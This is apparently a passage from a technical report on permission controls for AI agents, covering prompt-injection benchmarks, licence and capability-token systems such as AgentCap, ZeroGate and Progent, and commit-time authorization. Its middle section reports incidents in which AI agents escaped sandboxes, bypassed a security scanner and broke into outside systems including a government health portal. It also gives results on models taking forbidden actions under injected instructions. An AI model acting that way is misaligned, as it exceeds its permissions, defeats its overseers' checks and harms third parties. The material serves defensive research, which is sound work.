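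The tests of ScopeGate were encouraging but small. All 48 prepared attempts to get around it failed. The same attempts had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. Mellafe Zuvic then had a language model attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why each refused call was refused. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and all failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but ten is far too few to tell how often it would block ordinary work.

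The missing check matters only if models propose harmful calls. In a companion test of 27 models, the attacker's text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of cases on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%, with large differences within both groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it. The wording of the attack also made a great difference. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28.3% of cases when the injection was crude, and in 100% when it seemed to be part of the task.

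These percentages count attempts in a sealed test environment, and they come from single-turn scenarios that Mellafe Zuvic wrote alone, so they are a poor guide to actual losses. The finding about the toolkits is more dependable, because anyone can check the same versions of the source code. ScopeGate checks the contents of a call but not the rights of the person who asked for it. It would stop the forged account number, but the company with the shared agent would need a further rule to stop the salary request.

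### Escalation without an attacker

The ToolPrivBench results cast doubt on Ji and colleagues' assumption that only hostile input makes agents escalate. The agents in ToolPrivBench had permission to use the tools they chose, but in 2026 OpenAI reported several cases in which its agents got past barriers meant to stop them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, it worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of the restricted environment that should have blocked outside access, then posted its results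 on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

The failure closely resembles a prompt injection, because the model followed an instruction in outside material over one from its own operators. But there was no attacker, and the benchmark's instructions were reasonable for the people who normally read them, so a filter that looks for malicious text would have found none. This was an escalation by either definition, since the model had no permission to reach GitHub and its task did not require it to.

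In another case from the same post, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the attempt, and the model found a way around it. The model wrote that it was bypassing the scanner, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI suspended access to the model, added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish, and later restored limited access. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but the post gives no figures. OpenAI also reports that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept the model within bounds for longer. A limit stated only in the instructions may therefore lose its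 effect as the work goes on.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious of the 2026 cases. It reports that in July several models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows that an agent can go well beyond its assignment without an outsider's encouragement, though the same models might behave differently as public products because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the evaluations.

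According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and computing power for a task that might be impossible. This is a problem for the stricter definition of escalation. If an agent can complete a task only by exceeding its permissions, a break-in could count as an action that the request requires, in which case it would not be escalation under that definition. It would still be escalation under the classical definition, because the agent has no permission to break in, however useful that might be.

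### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident, largely from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

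OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. According to the email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access.

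The break-in is well established, since OpenAI admitted it and Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness existed. The claim that no patient records were involved relies more heavily on OpenAI's own review, but it is plausible. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that the portal does not hold such records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network.

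The agent's actions elsewhere are less clear. In September, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that its contact with three other sites, including the health institute's, appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to the later timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data from that institute. Both accounts can be true if the attempt failed, but "entirely normal" would still be too generous a description.

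The incident also complicates the classical definition because, on the open internet, the owner of each site helps determine what an agent may do there. OpenAI could give its agent access to the web, which included opening a public statistics page, but it had no power to let anyone read Services Australia's internal files.

### What is known about motive

Marles said that the agent had decided to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it some information, and Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Both described an agent that met refusals and then got in another way, and both took this to mean that it understood the refusals as prohibitions and defied them. But it might have treated them as technical faults, like a broken link. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" does not show which interpretation is right, because it concerns the company's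 intentions and not the agent's reasons.

The government's inquiry has not publicly resolved this. On 10 November, Albanese announced that the government had accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that the government did not release the review's findings. CNA says that Australia will require AI companies to report such incidents, but the recommendation Bot Mutiny quotes is only that the government should "consider" doing so.

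The evidence of purpose is better in the security scanner case, where the model wrote that it meant to get around the block. But the public has only OpenAI's description of what the model wrote.

A program such as ScopeGate would refuse a forbidden payment whatever led the model to propose it. The reason matters more for training and for the design of error messages. A clear message such as "you may not do this" could prevent some break-ins if agents mistake prohibitions for faults, but it would achieve little if they recognise the prohibition and ignore it.

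Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents exceed their tasks in this way. The closest thing to a count is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI models. The June 2026 version lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations and two from companies that reported them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened in real use.

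The catalogue can't show how often such incidents occur, because METR selected the most interesting cases from its own evaluations and relied heavily on what companies chose to publish. Twenty-one of the public cases come from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may reflect Anthropic's willingness to report as much as its agents' behaviour. METR also warns that worse incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed. The agent showed some degree of deception in 25 of the 44 cases, but it never effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the cases if it had been in place.

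## Licences that activate a tool for one purpose and a limited time

The office assistant can send money at any time, although the firm pays bills only occasionally. A licence narrows this permission. It is a checkable, revocable record that activates a tool for a named holder, purpose and period. The tool does not run without a valid licence, even if the model calls it. Papers on agents also call a licence a capability token, a pass or a permit.

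A licence to pay the March invoice might have these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Holder | The office assistant, in its current session |
| Action | Send a payment |
| Resource | The firm's current account |
| Purpose | Pay a bill |
| Conditions | The payee is a known supplier |
| Expiry | 30 seconds after issue |
| Number of uses | One |

Software outside the model has to issue and check the licence. An issuer decides whether to grant the licence and signs it, so that nobody can forge or edit it unnoticed. A gateway in front of the tool refuses any call without a valid licence. Expiry and a limit on uses don't achieve much alone, since a single payment to a thief takes less than 30 seconds. The licence's other conditions therefore matter at least as much as the time limit.

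### Older forms of the idea

Hardy's capabilities combined the name of a resource with the authority to use it, but they did not have to expire or be limited to one purpose. Role-based access control, which became common in the 1990s, added an activation step. An employee who holds the roles of clerk and auditor can choose to activate only the clerk role for a session, and the auditor's permissions are then unavailable.

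Publishers of digital films, music and books wanted more detailed terms. XrML, a rights language from around 2000, expressed a licence as a set of grants, each giving someone a right over a resource under stated conditions. A similar language, the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), began in 2001 and became a web standard in February 2018, according to Dublin Core, an organisation for metadata standards. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) presents it as a language for statements about how people may use content and services. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* defines a policy as a group of permissions and prohibitions. In one of W3C's examples, a permission names a film, the action "display" and a start date of 1 January 2019. ODRL can also limit how many times someone carries out an action, according to the list of its terms in RDFLib, a programming library.

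Most of these systems decide once, before access begins. Park and Sandhu's *Towards Usage Control Models* combined access control, trust management and digital rights management under the name usage control. Their 2004 paper, *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, bases each decision on authorizations, obligations and conditions. An obligation is something the user must do, such as accepting an agreement, and a condition is a fact about the environment, such as the time of day. The model also has continuity, meaning that checks continue during use, and mutability, meaning that use can change the facts that later decisions depend on. A licence that stops working after one call is a simple case of mutability, and revoking a licence mid-task requires continuity.

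Macaroons, a type of credential from 2014, made it easy to pass on limited authority because the holder can add restrictions, called caveats, before giving one to someone else. Wang (2026) notes in *ZeroGate* that Biscuit, a related token format, can already bind a token to the content of a single request. The recent agent systems therefore contribute less to the idea of a licence than to the rules for issuing one when the model requesting it can be manipulated.

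### One payment in AgentCap

AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, puts a policy engine and a gateway between the agent and its tools. Their banking policy contains a grant called send_money, with these terms:

- The agent may write to the bank account's transfers, to pay a bill or send a payment.
- It must have a trust score of at least 0.8 and already hold a valid licence to check the balance.
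- The licence lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
- The recipient must have support in trusted context, such as the user's own request.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the March invoice, and the policy treats the firm's supplier list as trusted. The model proposes a payment with an account number, an amount and a declared purpose, "pay_bill". A wrapper around the tools intercepts the proposal and asks the policy engine for a licence. The engine issues one only if all seven of these conditions hold:

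1. AgentCap has not put the agent in a sandbox, where it has no powers.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. The protected arguments, here the recipient, come from acceptable sources.
4. The grant permits the declared purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds every prerequisite licence in the same session.
7. The new licence would not complete a forbidden combination with licences the agent already holds.

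If any condition fails, the engine refuses the request, records the reason and tells the agent, which can look for another way to do the task. Otherwise it signs a token that specifies the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of calls. The token also contains a reference to the decision record, which helps an investigator trace a payment back to its approval.

The agent then presents the token with its call. The gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked and still has a call left. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the action and resource match. If every check passes, the gateway forwards the payment and the token is used up. To pay another bill, the agent has to pass all seven checks again. An unused token expires after 30 seconds.

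The recipient check deals with the forged account number. AgentCap records the source of each value the agent receives, and it rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted material such as the invoice. It accepts the same number if the supplier list also contains it. A new supplier whose number appears only on its first invoice would therefore have to wait until someone at the firm confirmed it. The delay is probably acceptable, since a bookkeeper ought to make the same check.

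The grant's balance condition only requires the agent to hold a licence for checking the balance, which doesn't prove that the account contains enough money. The grant protects only the choice of recipient, so an altered invoice could still lead the model to pay €950 instead of €480. The policy language also has no field for a maximum amount, so the firm would have to enforce its €1,000 limit elsewhere.

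### Why a declared purpose is weak evidence

In AgentCap, the model itself declares the purpose of a licence, choosing from a short list that comes with the tool. This weakens what looks like the most important field of the licence, the one that connects the tool with the user's task. If an injected instruction causes the model to pay a thief, the model can label that payment "pay_bill" as easily as any other. It may even do so by mistake, because the attacker may have presented the payment as a real bill.

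Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept this. They use the declared purpose to tie a licence to one of the uses that the policy's author approved in advance, not as proof of good behaviour. This can stop clumsy misuse, such as requesting the payment tool for a customer support purpose, and it leaves a useful record. It can't distinguish an honest payment from a dishonest one with the same label. The recipient check is much stronger because it depends on where the account number came from, not on how the model describes its actions.

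A purpose would be better evidence if it came from a source other than the model. For example, the firm's accounting software could create a payment task when an employee approves an invoice, and the licence could refer to that task. Somebody would still have to decide which calls the task justifies, which is again the problem of finding *T(q)*.

### Passing a licence to another agent

An agent that divides its work among other agents may need to pass on some of its authority. AgentCap, like DelegateGuard, never lets authority widen on the way, a rule called attenuation. Let a licence have action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry time *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, which is the number of further times holders can pass it on. The child's licence, with primed letters, is valid only if

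*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

For example, a supervisor agent with a licence to read the invoice folder may give part of that licence to a clerk agent, which may give part of its share to a checker agent.

| | Supervisor | Clerk | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | Read invoices | Read invoices | Read invoices |
| Calls | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Expires at | 12:05 | 12:03 | 12:02 |
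| Remaining depth | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both steps satisfy the formula. The clerk could not have given the checker five calls or an expiry time of 12:04, although the supervisor's licence would have allowed both. The checker can't pass its licence on, because the licence's depth is zero and can't go lower. Depth falls at every step, so every chain of delegation must end. The policy must also name which types of agent may delegate to each other. Here it would need one rule for the supervisor and clerk and another for the clerk and checker.

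When the checker uses its licence, the gateway works back along the chain. It verifies each agent's signature, confirms that each step narrowed the authority, and checks that nobody has revoked any licence. If the firm revokes the supervisor's licence, the clerk's and checker's licences stop working too. Under this arrangement, Ji and colleagues' search agent could still message the lock agent, but the message would carry no authority to open the door.

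The formula compares each child licence only with its parent, so a supervisor with 10 calls could give 10 to each of three clerks. Each clerk's licence would satisfy the formula, but together they would allow 30 calls. To prevent this, the gateway has to count all calls made under the parent licence and its descendants against one total.

### Revocation and trust scores

A licence ends at its expiry time unless someone revokes it earlier. Revocation works only if the gateway receives notice of it before the next call. It can't undo a call that has already gone through, so the firm would still have to recover a stolen payment from the bank.

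AgentCap revokes licences automatically when an agent behaves suspiciously. It gives each agent a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. After a normal outcome the score becomes *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), and after an anomaly it becomes 0.7*t*. Refused requests count as anomalies, and so do completed calls that the host software labels as abnormal. An agent that starts at 0.8 has a score of 0.56 after one anomaly, 0.392 after two and 0.274 after three. By default, the agent loses its power to change things after the second anomaly. After the third, its score is below 0.3, so AgentCap revokes all its licences and puts it in the sandbox.

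The send_money grant requires a score of 0.8, which is also the default starting score. With both settings in force, a single refusal drops an assistant that starts at 0.8 to 0.56, and it can't get another payment licence until 79 normal outcomes bring it back to 0.8. An attacker who can't steal any money could still stop the firm from paying its bills by planting text that leads the assistant to make requests that are refused.

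Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 combinations of settings. In every trial, one to ten anomalies led to the sandbox, and the legitimate request still went through. This confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often an honest agent would lock itself out through ordinary mistakes.

### What AgentCap's tests found

AgentCap reduced attack success in all four combinations of model and benchmark:

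| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Utility under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in clean-task utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% | 5.9 points |

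The fall in attack success is far too large to be an accident of a single run. The drop in performance on clean tasks is less certain. AgentDojo has 97 clean tasks and InjecAgent has 51, so the four drops amount to a net loss of about three, seven, six and three tasks, and another run could easily change such small numbers.

The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o fall into three groups. In the first, the attacker only wanted the agent to write something in its answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. In the second, the attacker targeted an argument that the policy did not protect, such as the amount in the payment example. In the third, the attacker's value reached a protected argument through a field that the policy's author had forgotten to label as untrusted. The last two groups result from mistakes in the policy, and any firm that writes its own policy could make similar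 ones.

A smaller controlled test shows why time limits are not enough. An agent with ambient authority made all three malicious calls, and AgentCap blocked all three. A simpler system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out. Issuing or verifying a licence typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the fuller checks added little delay.

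Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves after reading the benchmarks' tools and user tasks. They froze the policies before the tests and included no rules aimed at particular attack texts, which makes the comparison fair. But unlike any firm, they knew exactly which tasks the agent would face. The benchmarks' attackers also did not know about AgentCap, so they could not target its unprotected arguments. In AgentDojo, AgentCap beat Progent, a rival system in which a model writes the policies for each task, on both security and utility.

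The paper reports 949 attacked AgentDojo cases, but no whole number of successes out of 949 gives 33.23%. That figure matches 209 out of 629, the size of the original benchmark, and AgentCap's other attack and utility rates under attack also fit a total of 629 cases. This may be a reporting error, and it hardly affects the contrast between the protected and unprotected agents. It would matter more for the comparison with Progent, whose utility under attack fits 949 cases and not 629.

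### Binding a pass to one exact action

AgentCap's token specifies the action and the resource but not the call's arguments. The policy engine checks the recipient before issuing the token, but the gateway later checks only that the action and resource match. AgentCap therefore relies on its wrapper to send exactly the call that the engine approved.

In ZeroGate, an approval service examines one finished request and signs an ActionPass for it. The pass contains a fingerprint, a short code computed from the details of the request. For a file upload, these details include the destination, the file's name and length, and a code derived from its content. Just before sending the request, an adapter rebuilds these details from the outgoing data, and a gate compares their fingerprint with the one in the pass. Any difference requires a new pass, even if the changed request looks safer, such as a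 refund of 30 units instead of the approved 40.

The gate also has to stop anyone from using a pass twice. Each pass carries a nonce, a number meant for a single use. The gate checks the signature, expiry and limits, marks the nonce as used and writes a receipt in one database transaction, which either completes as a whole or changes nothing. When Wang had eight processes submit the same pass at once, the gate accepted only one submission. Testing also showed that, in an earlier version, a pass could expire while the gate waited for access to the database and still work, because the gate read the clock before the wait. The corrected gate reads it afterwards.

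Matching the exact action is far from enough. Wang wrote a set of test cases and ran several versions of the rules on them. The full version blocked all 1,360 forbidden requests. A similar policy that didn't compare actions allowed 140 of them, while one that compared only actions allowed 1,200. Those 1,200 requests matched their passes but should have been blocked for other reasons, such as a missing permission or an already used pass. Because Wang wrote both the cases and the expected answers, the test shows that the program follows its design but provides little evidence about real attacks.

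Exact passes suit work that an agent can prepare in advance. If the March invoice is due on Friday, the firm can approve the payment on Thursday, as long as the pass stays valid until then. Wang measured the benefit with 4,800 uploads to cloud storage. Preparing the pass early cut the 95th-percentile final wait for permission from 25.0 to 11.4 milliseconds with one worker, and from 334.0 to 9.8 milliseconds with 32 workers. But the whole process took longer on average, because each prepared pass had to wait for the rest of its batch. Preparation does not help when an agent learns the arguments of a call only at the last moment.

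The single-use guarantee holds only within one database, so two offices with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass. The gate also compares the pass with a stored copy of the policy, which may be out of date. The storage service in Wang's experiment accepted the receipt without verifying it, so an agent that held the service's access credential could have forged one.

### Approvals that lapse before the effect

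ZeroGate uses up the pass before it sends the request, so a crash between the two steps leaves the pass used and nothing uploaded. It is more dangerous for an action to go ahead after its approval has been withdrawn. For example, a manager may approve a payment and then withdraw the approval because the supplier has sent a corrected invoice. If the assistant has already read the approval and prepared the call, the payment may still go through.

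*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) documents this in three agent products that people use, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. It collects 17 security advisories, which are public notices of faults that the makers have since fixed. In five cases, an approval remained in force after a relevant change. For example, one product ran a script that the user had approved before someone rewrote it. In the other 12, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the display had left out. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show what can go wrong but not how common it is across products.

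Santos-Grueiro proposes that the system which makes the change should check the authority at the moment of the change. This is commit-time authorization. It requires at least one complete justification, with five parts:

- a permission that is still in force;
- facts that are still true, such as the version of the invoice that the manager approved;
- any earlier steps that the action depends on, now complete;
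- an exact match between the permission and the request;
- a route that nobody has cancelled, such as a branch of the agent's work that is still active.

All five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves version 7 of a payment order, and a colleague then edits it to make version 8. A second manager approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval, so only the approval of version 7 is still in force. Software that checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval refers to the current version will pass both checks and pay, although no approval in force covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro produced this fault only in constructed cases, but it is an easy mistake to make when different services hold the approvals and the orders.

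The check and the change must also form one indivisible step, or the approval could lapse between them. This is simple when one database holds both the approval and the payment. With two services, the approval service can issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use licence for the exact change, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. A reservation can stay valid after the approval behind it has lapsed, so a short lifetime limits the damage. But if the lifetime is too short, legitimate work fails. In one test with 16 workers sharing a single client program, almost no changes finished within 100 milliseconds, but nearly 99% finished within a second when each worker had its own target.

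An experiment by Santos-Grueiro bears on whether a careful model could avoid the problem by itself. Five models received tasks whose instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model and setting, an approval or a fact behind it changed partway through. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task through an unauthorized change.

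| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The counts for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs that its provider's safety filter blocked. A timely notice helped every model, and the three strongest almost never went ahead after receiving one. A status tool helped much less because most models seldom used it. Some failures in the first column were unavoidable because no tool in those runs could have revealed the change.

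No model can catch a withdrawal if it gets no turn between the withdrawal and the tool call. LangChain's approval feature shows the proposed call to a person, waits for a decision and then runs the call without giving the model another turn. When the facts changed during the wait, LangChain carried out all 28 affected changes. With Santos-Grueiro's check in place, the system refused all 28.

An agent can continue its task after a change is refused. In a set of programming tasks, agents had permission to publish their code to a live site, with a test site as an approved fallback. In 12 runs by the three strongest models, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the permission for the live site without telling the agents. The check blocked every attempt to publish there, and in 11 of the runs the agent published to the test site instead. The instructions had told the agents to use this fallback, and without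 that instruction they might have responded in a less orderly way.

### Effects that outlast the licence

An agent can use a licence properly and still gain a power that lasts much longer than the licence, because the expiry limits only when the agent may act. For example, an assistant with a 30-second licence to open an account at a cloud provider could obtain a credential that works for years.

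In Zhu and Wang's system, the separate check on each new resource comes at the end of six steps:

1. **Propose:** the agent asks for a resource, and the system checks whether it may.
2. **Reserve:** the system sets aside the money or quota.
3. **Dispatch:** it sends the order to the provider.
4. **Quarantine:** it puts whatever comes back into a vault that the agent can't open.
5. **Resolve:** it finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do.
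6. **Activate:** it decides whether the agent may use the resource.

The fifth step handles cases like the cloud computer that came with an administrator's credential even though its receipt was in order. A rule that checks only the receipt can't distinguish that computer from a safe one, so it must admit both or refuse both. The system therefore inspects the computer's roles, network access and other settings at the provider. If it can't determine a setting, it must assume a proven upper limit for that setting or leave the computer in quarantine.

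Before activating a permission, the system checks everything the agent already holds. If a policy allows an agent to read sensitive files or publish to the web but not both, the system refuses whichever power the agent requests second. It also counts resources across all current permissions that share an issuer, a controller and a policy version, so an agent can't get round a limit of one worker by requesting another under a second permission. Counting this way also suggests how to close the gap in AgentCap's delegation formula, where each clerk's licence is within bounds but the total is not.

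After activation, the agent receives a handle instead of the credential itself. The handle is a reference that works only through the system's own gateway. Each protected use requires its own single-use permit, and the gateway rechecks that the resource and the original permission are valid. If the firm withdraws the permission, the handle stops working, even though the provider would still accept the credential.

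The assistant can also keep the authority it bought after the money is returned. Suppose it buys an access key for €20 and then obtains a refund, but the key still works. If the system treated the refund as the end of the purchase, the assistant could buy another key and hold two under a limit of one. In Zhu and Wang's system, the first key therefore counts towards the limit until the provider confirms that it no longer exists or the system has permanently blocked it. The system also doesn't assume that an order has failed when it times out, and it quarantines anything that arrives late.

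In tests, their rules accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, across five kinds of resource including credentials and other agents. The sequences were simulated and involved no real purchases or accounts. A more realistic test used Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. The test created each container without starting it, inspected its settings, and inspected them again just before the start. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start. Two legitimate cases are too few to show how often the system would obstruct ordinary work.

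The scheme depends on providers that can report exactly what they have delivered, and on a gateway that the agent can't bypass. A cloud provider with detailed records of roles and network settings could report this, but an ordinary website that emails a password to whoever signs up could not. If the agent can read that mailbox, it also gets the password before any check takes place.

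## What a policy rule contains: tool, condition and effect

A licence activates the payment tool, but someone must first decide which payments the firm will accept. Most firms would start with ordinary language. Suppose the owner gives the office assistant these instructions: "Pay invoices up to €500 to known payees. Ask me above that. Never pay a payee named only in an email."

A policy rule that software can check names a tool, states conditions on the call, and assigns an effect to the calls that meet them. Some languages also let a rule apply only in certain modes of the agent. The owner's instructions break down as follows:

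| Words | Part of the rule | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | Tool | The name of the payment tool, send_money |
| "invoices" | Condition | A record that the payment settles an invoice |
| "up to €500" | Condition | The amount and currency |
| "known payees" | Condition | The payee's account number and the supplier list |
| "named only in an email" | Condition | The places where the account number appeared |
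| "Pay", "Ask me", "Never" | Effects | Allow, ask a person, deny |

The instructions have a gap. If the owner asks the assistant to pay a new plumber and types in the account number, the plumber is not yet a known payee, but the number did not come from an email either. A human bookkeeper would probably just pay or check with the owner. Software needs a definite answer, so suppose the firm chooses to ask:

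| Payee | Up to €500 | Above €500 |
|---|---|---|
| On the supplier list | Allow | Ask |
| Named by the owner but not on the list | Ask | Ask |
| Named only in an email | Deny | Deny |

The assistant's existing limit of €1,000 still applies to all of these payments.

### Progent's grammar

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules, each with this form:

*E t* when { *e*₁, *e*₂, … }, fallback *f*

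*E* is the effect, either allow or forbid, and *t* is the tool. Each *e* is a condition on the tool's arguments, and the rule applies only if all its conditions hold. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match text against a pattern or check the length of a list. It can also combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback *f* determines what happens in place of a blocked call. Progent can stop the agent, let the user decide, or return an error message to the model. Shi and colleagues normally have it return a message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

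With SUPPLIERS standing for the list of known account numbers, the firm could write two rules:

```
allow send_money
  when { recipient in SUPPLIERS, 0 < amount, amount <= 500 },
  fallback return "Payment not allowed"

forbid send_money
  when { recipient in SUPPLIERS, 500 < amount },
  fallback request user inspection
```

The allow rule needs a lower bound because −50 is also less than 500.

When the model proposes a payment, Progent selects the rules for send_money and checks the forbid rules before the allow rules. The first rule whose conditions all hold decides the outcome. If none applies, Progent blocks the call. Progent therefore allows a payment of €480 to the paper supplier and refers one of €620 to the owner. A payment of €480 to a forged account number matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it, and the assistant can carry on with the other bills.

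In Progent, asking a person is a fallback rather than an effect. In the published procedure, a fallback in a rule runs only when a forbid rule applies, and a call that fails an allow rule gets the default refusal. The firm therefore needs a forbid rule to have a person asked about payments it may well want to make. Other systems treat asking as a separate outcome. The permission function in *Agentao* (2026) returns allow, prompt or deny. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) adds a fourth outcome, transform, which changes a call or its result, for example by removing a password from the output.

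Progent's rules can't reproduce the middle row of the firm's table. A call to send_money contains an account number but no record of who supplied it, so the plumber's number looks the same as a stranger's. The firm can block both payments or send both to the owner for approval. Asking the owner is more convenient, but a busy owner might approve an attacker's forged invoice. The rules also can't check whether an invoice exists.

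### How Progent performed

Progent stopped most attacks in its tests, even with conditions that checked only arguments. Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules for each task, updating them as the agent learned more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checked whether each update widened the policy. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user.

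| Test | Attack success |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, initial rules never updated | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, every widening approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, person reviews the rules | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, every widening approved | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules written by hand | 0% |

Agents with Progent completed about as many of the users' own tasks as agents without it. Conditions on arguments seem to explain part of this result. Shi and colleagues also tested AgentDojo's tool filter, which can only keep or remove a whole tool. The filter stopped fewer attacks than Progent, and agents using it completed fewer of the users' tasks.

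The two zeros are less impressive than they look because both depend on people knowing what to trust. For the AgentDojo review, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who never allows unrestricted payments and refuses to add a malicious address to the list of recipients. A real reviewer has to recognise the address as malicious, which an altered invoice is designed to prevent. On ASB, the people writing the rules could use their knowledge of which tools were trustworthy. The model that wrote rules did not have this information, and most of its failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

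The AgentDojo figures also leave out two of the benchmark's attacker goals, in which the attacker persuades the agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead even a human without any injection. This is reasonable, but it means the figures exclude a kind of attack that Progent cannot stop, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. Shi and colleagues also corrected the results for one Slack task by hand, because the benchmark counted a blocked call as a successful attack.

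The result mostly held when Shi and colleagues changed the models. Attack success stayed below 5% with GPT-4o as the agent, whichever model wrote the rules. When GPT-4o wrote them, the rules reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. Attack success was around 1% for agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's agent toolkit, and for the coding agent OpenHands. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of the improvement may differ for current ones.

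Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at Progent, including one that told the rule-writing model to allow every tool. These raised attack success only slightly, even though the test approved every change that loosened the rules. This result is more reassuring than the main one, because most benchmark attacks are not designed to get around the defence.

### What conditions can read

To express all of the owner's instructions, the firm needs conditions based on more than the call's arguments. Each condition's strength depends on who supplies the value it tests and who could tamper with that value.

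| The condition reads | Example | Who supplies the value | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The amount is at most €500 | The model | An attacker, through injected text |
| The user behind the request | The owner made the request | The login system and the software that passes on its answer | Someone with a stolen login, or the agent if it can fill in the field |
| Session state | The assistant has checked the balance | A log outside the model | The agent, through its choice of calls, or an attacker, through a false tool result |
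| Time and budget | At most ten payments today | The gateway's clock and counters | The agent, which can wait or use up the budget |
| Source of the data | The account number appears outside email | Software that labels incoming data | An attacker who finds a mislabelled channel |
| Declared purpose | The payment settles an invoice | The model | The agent or an attacker |

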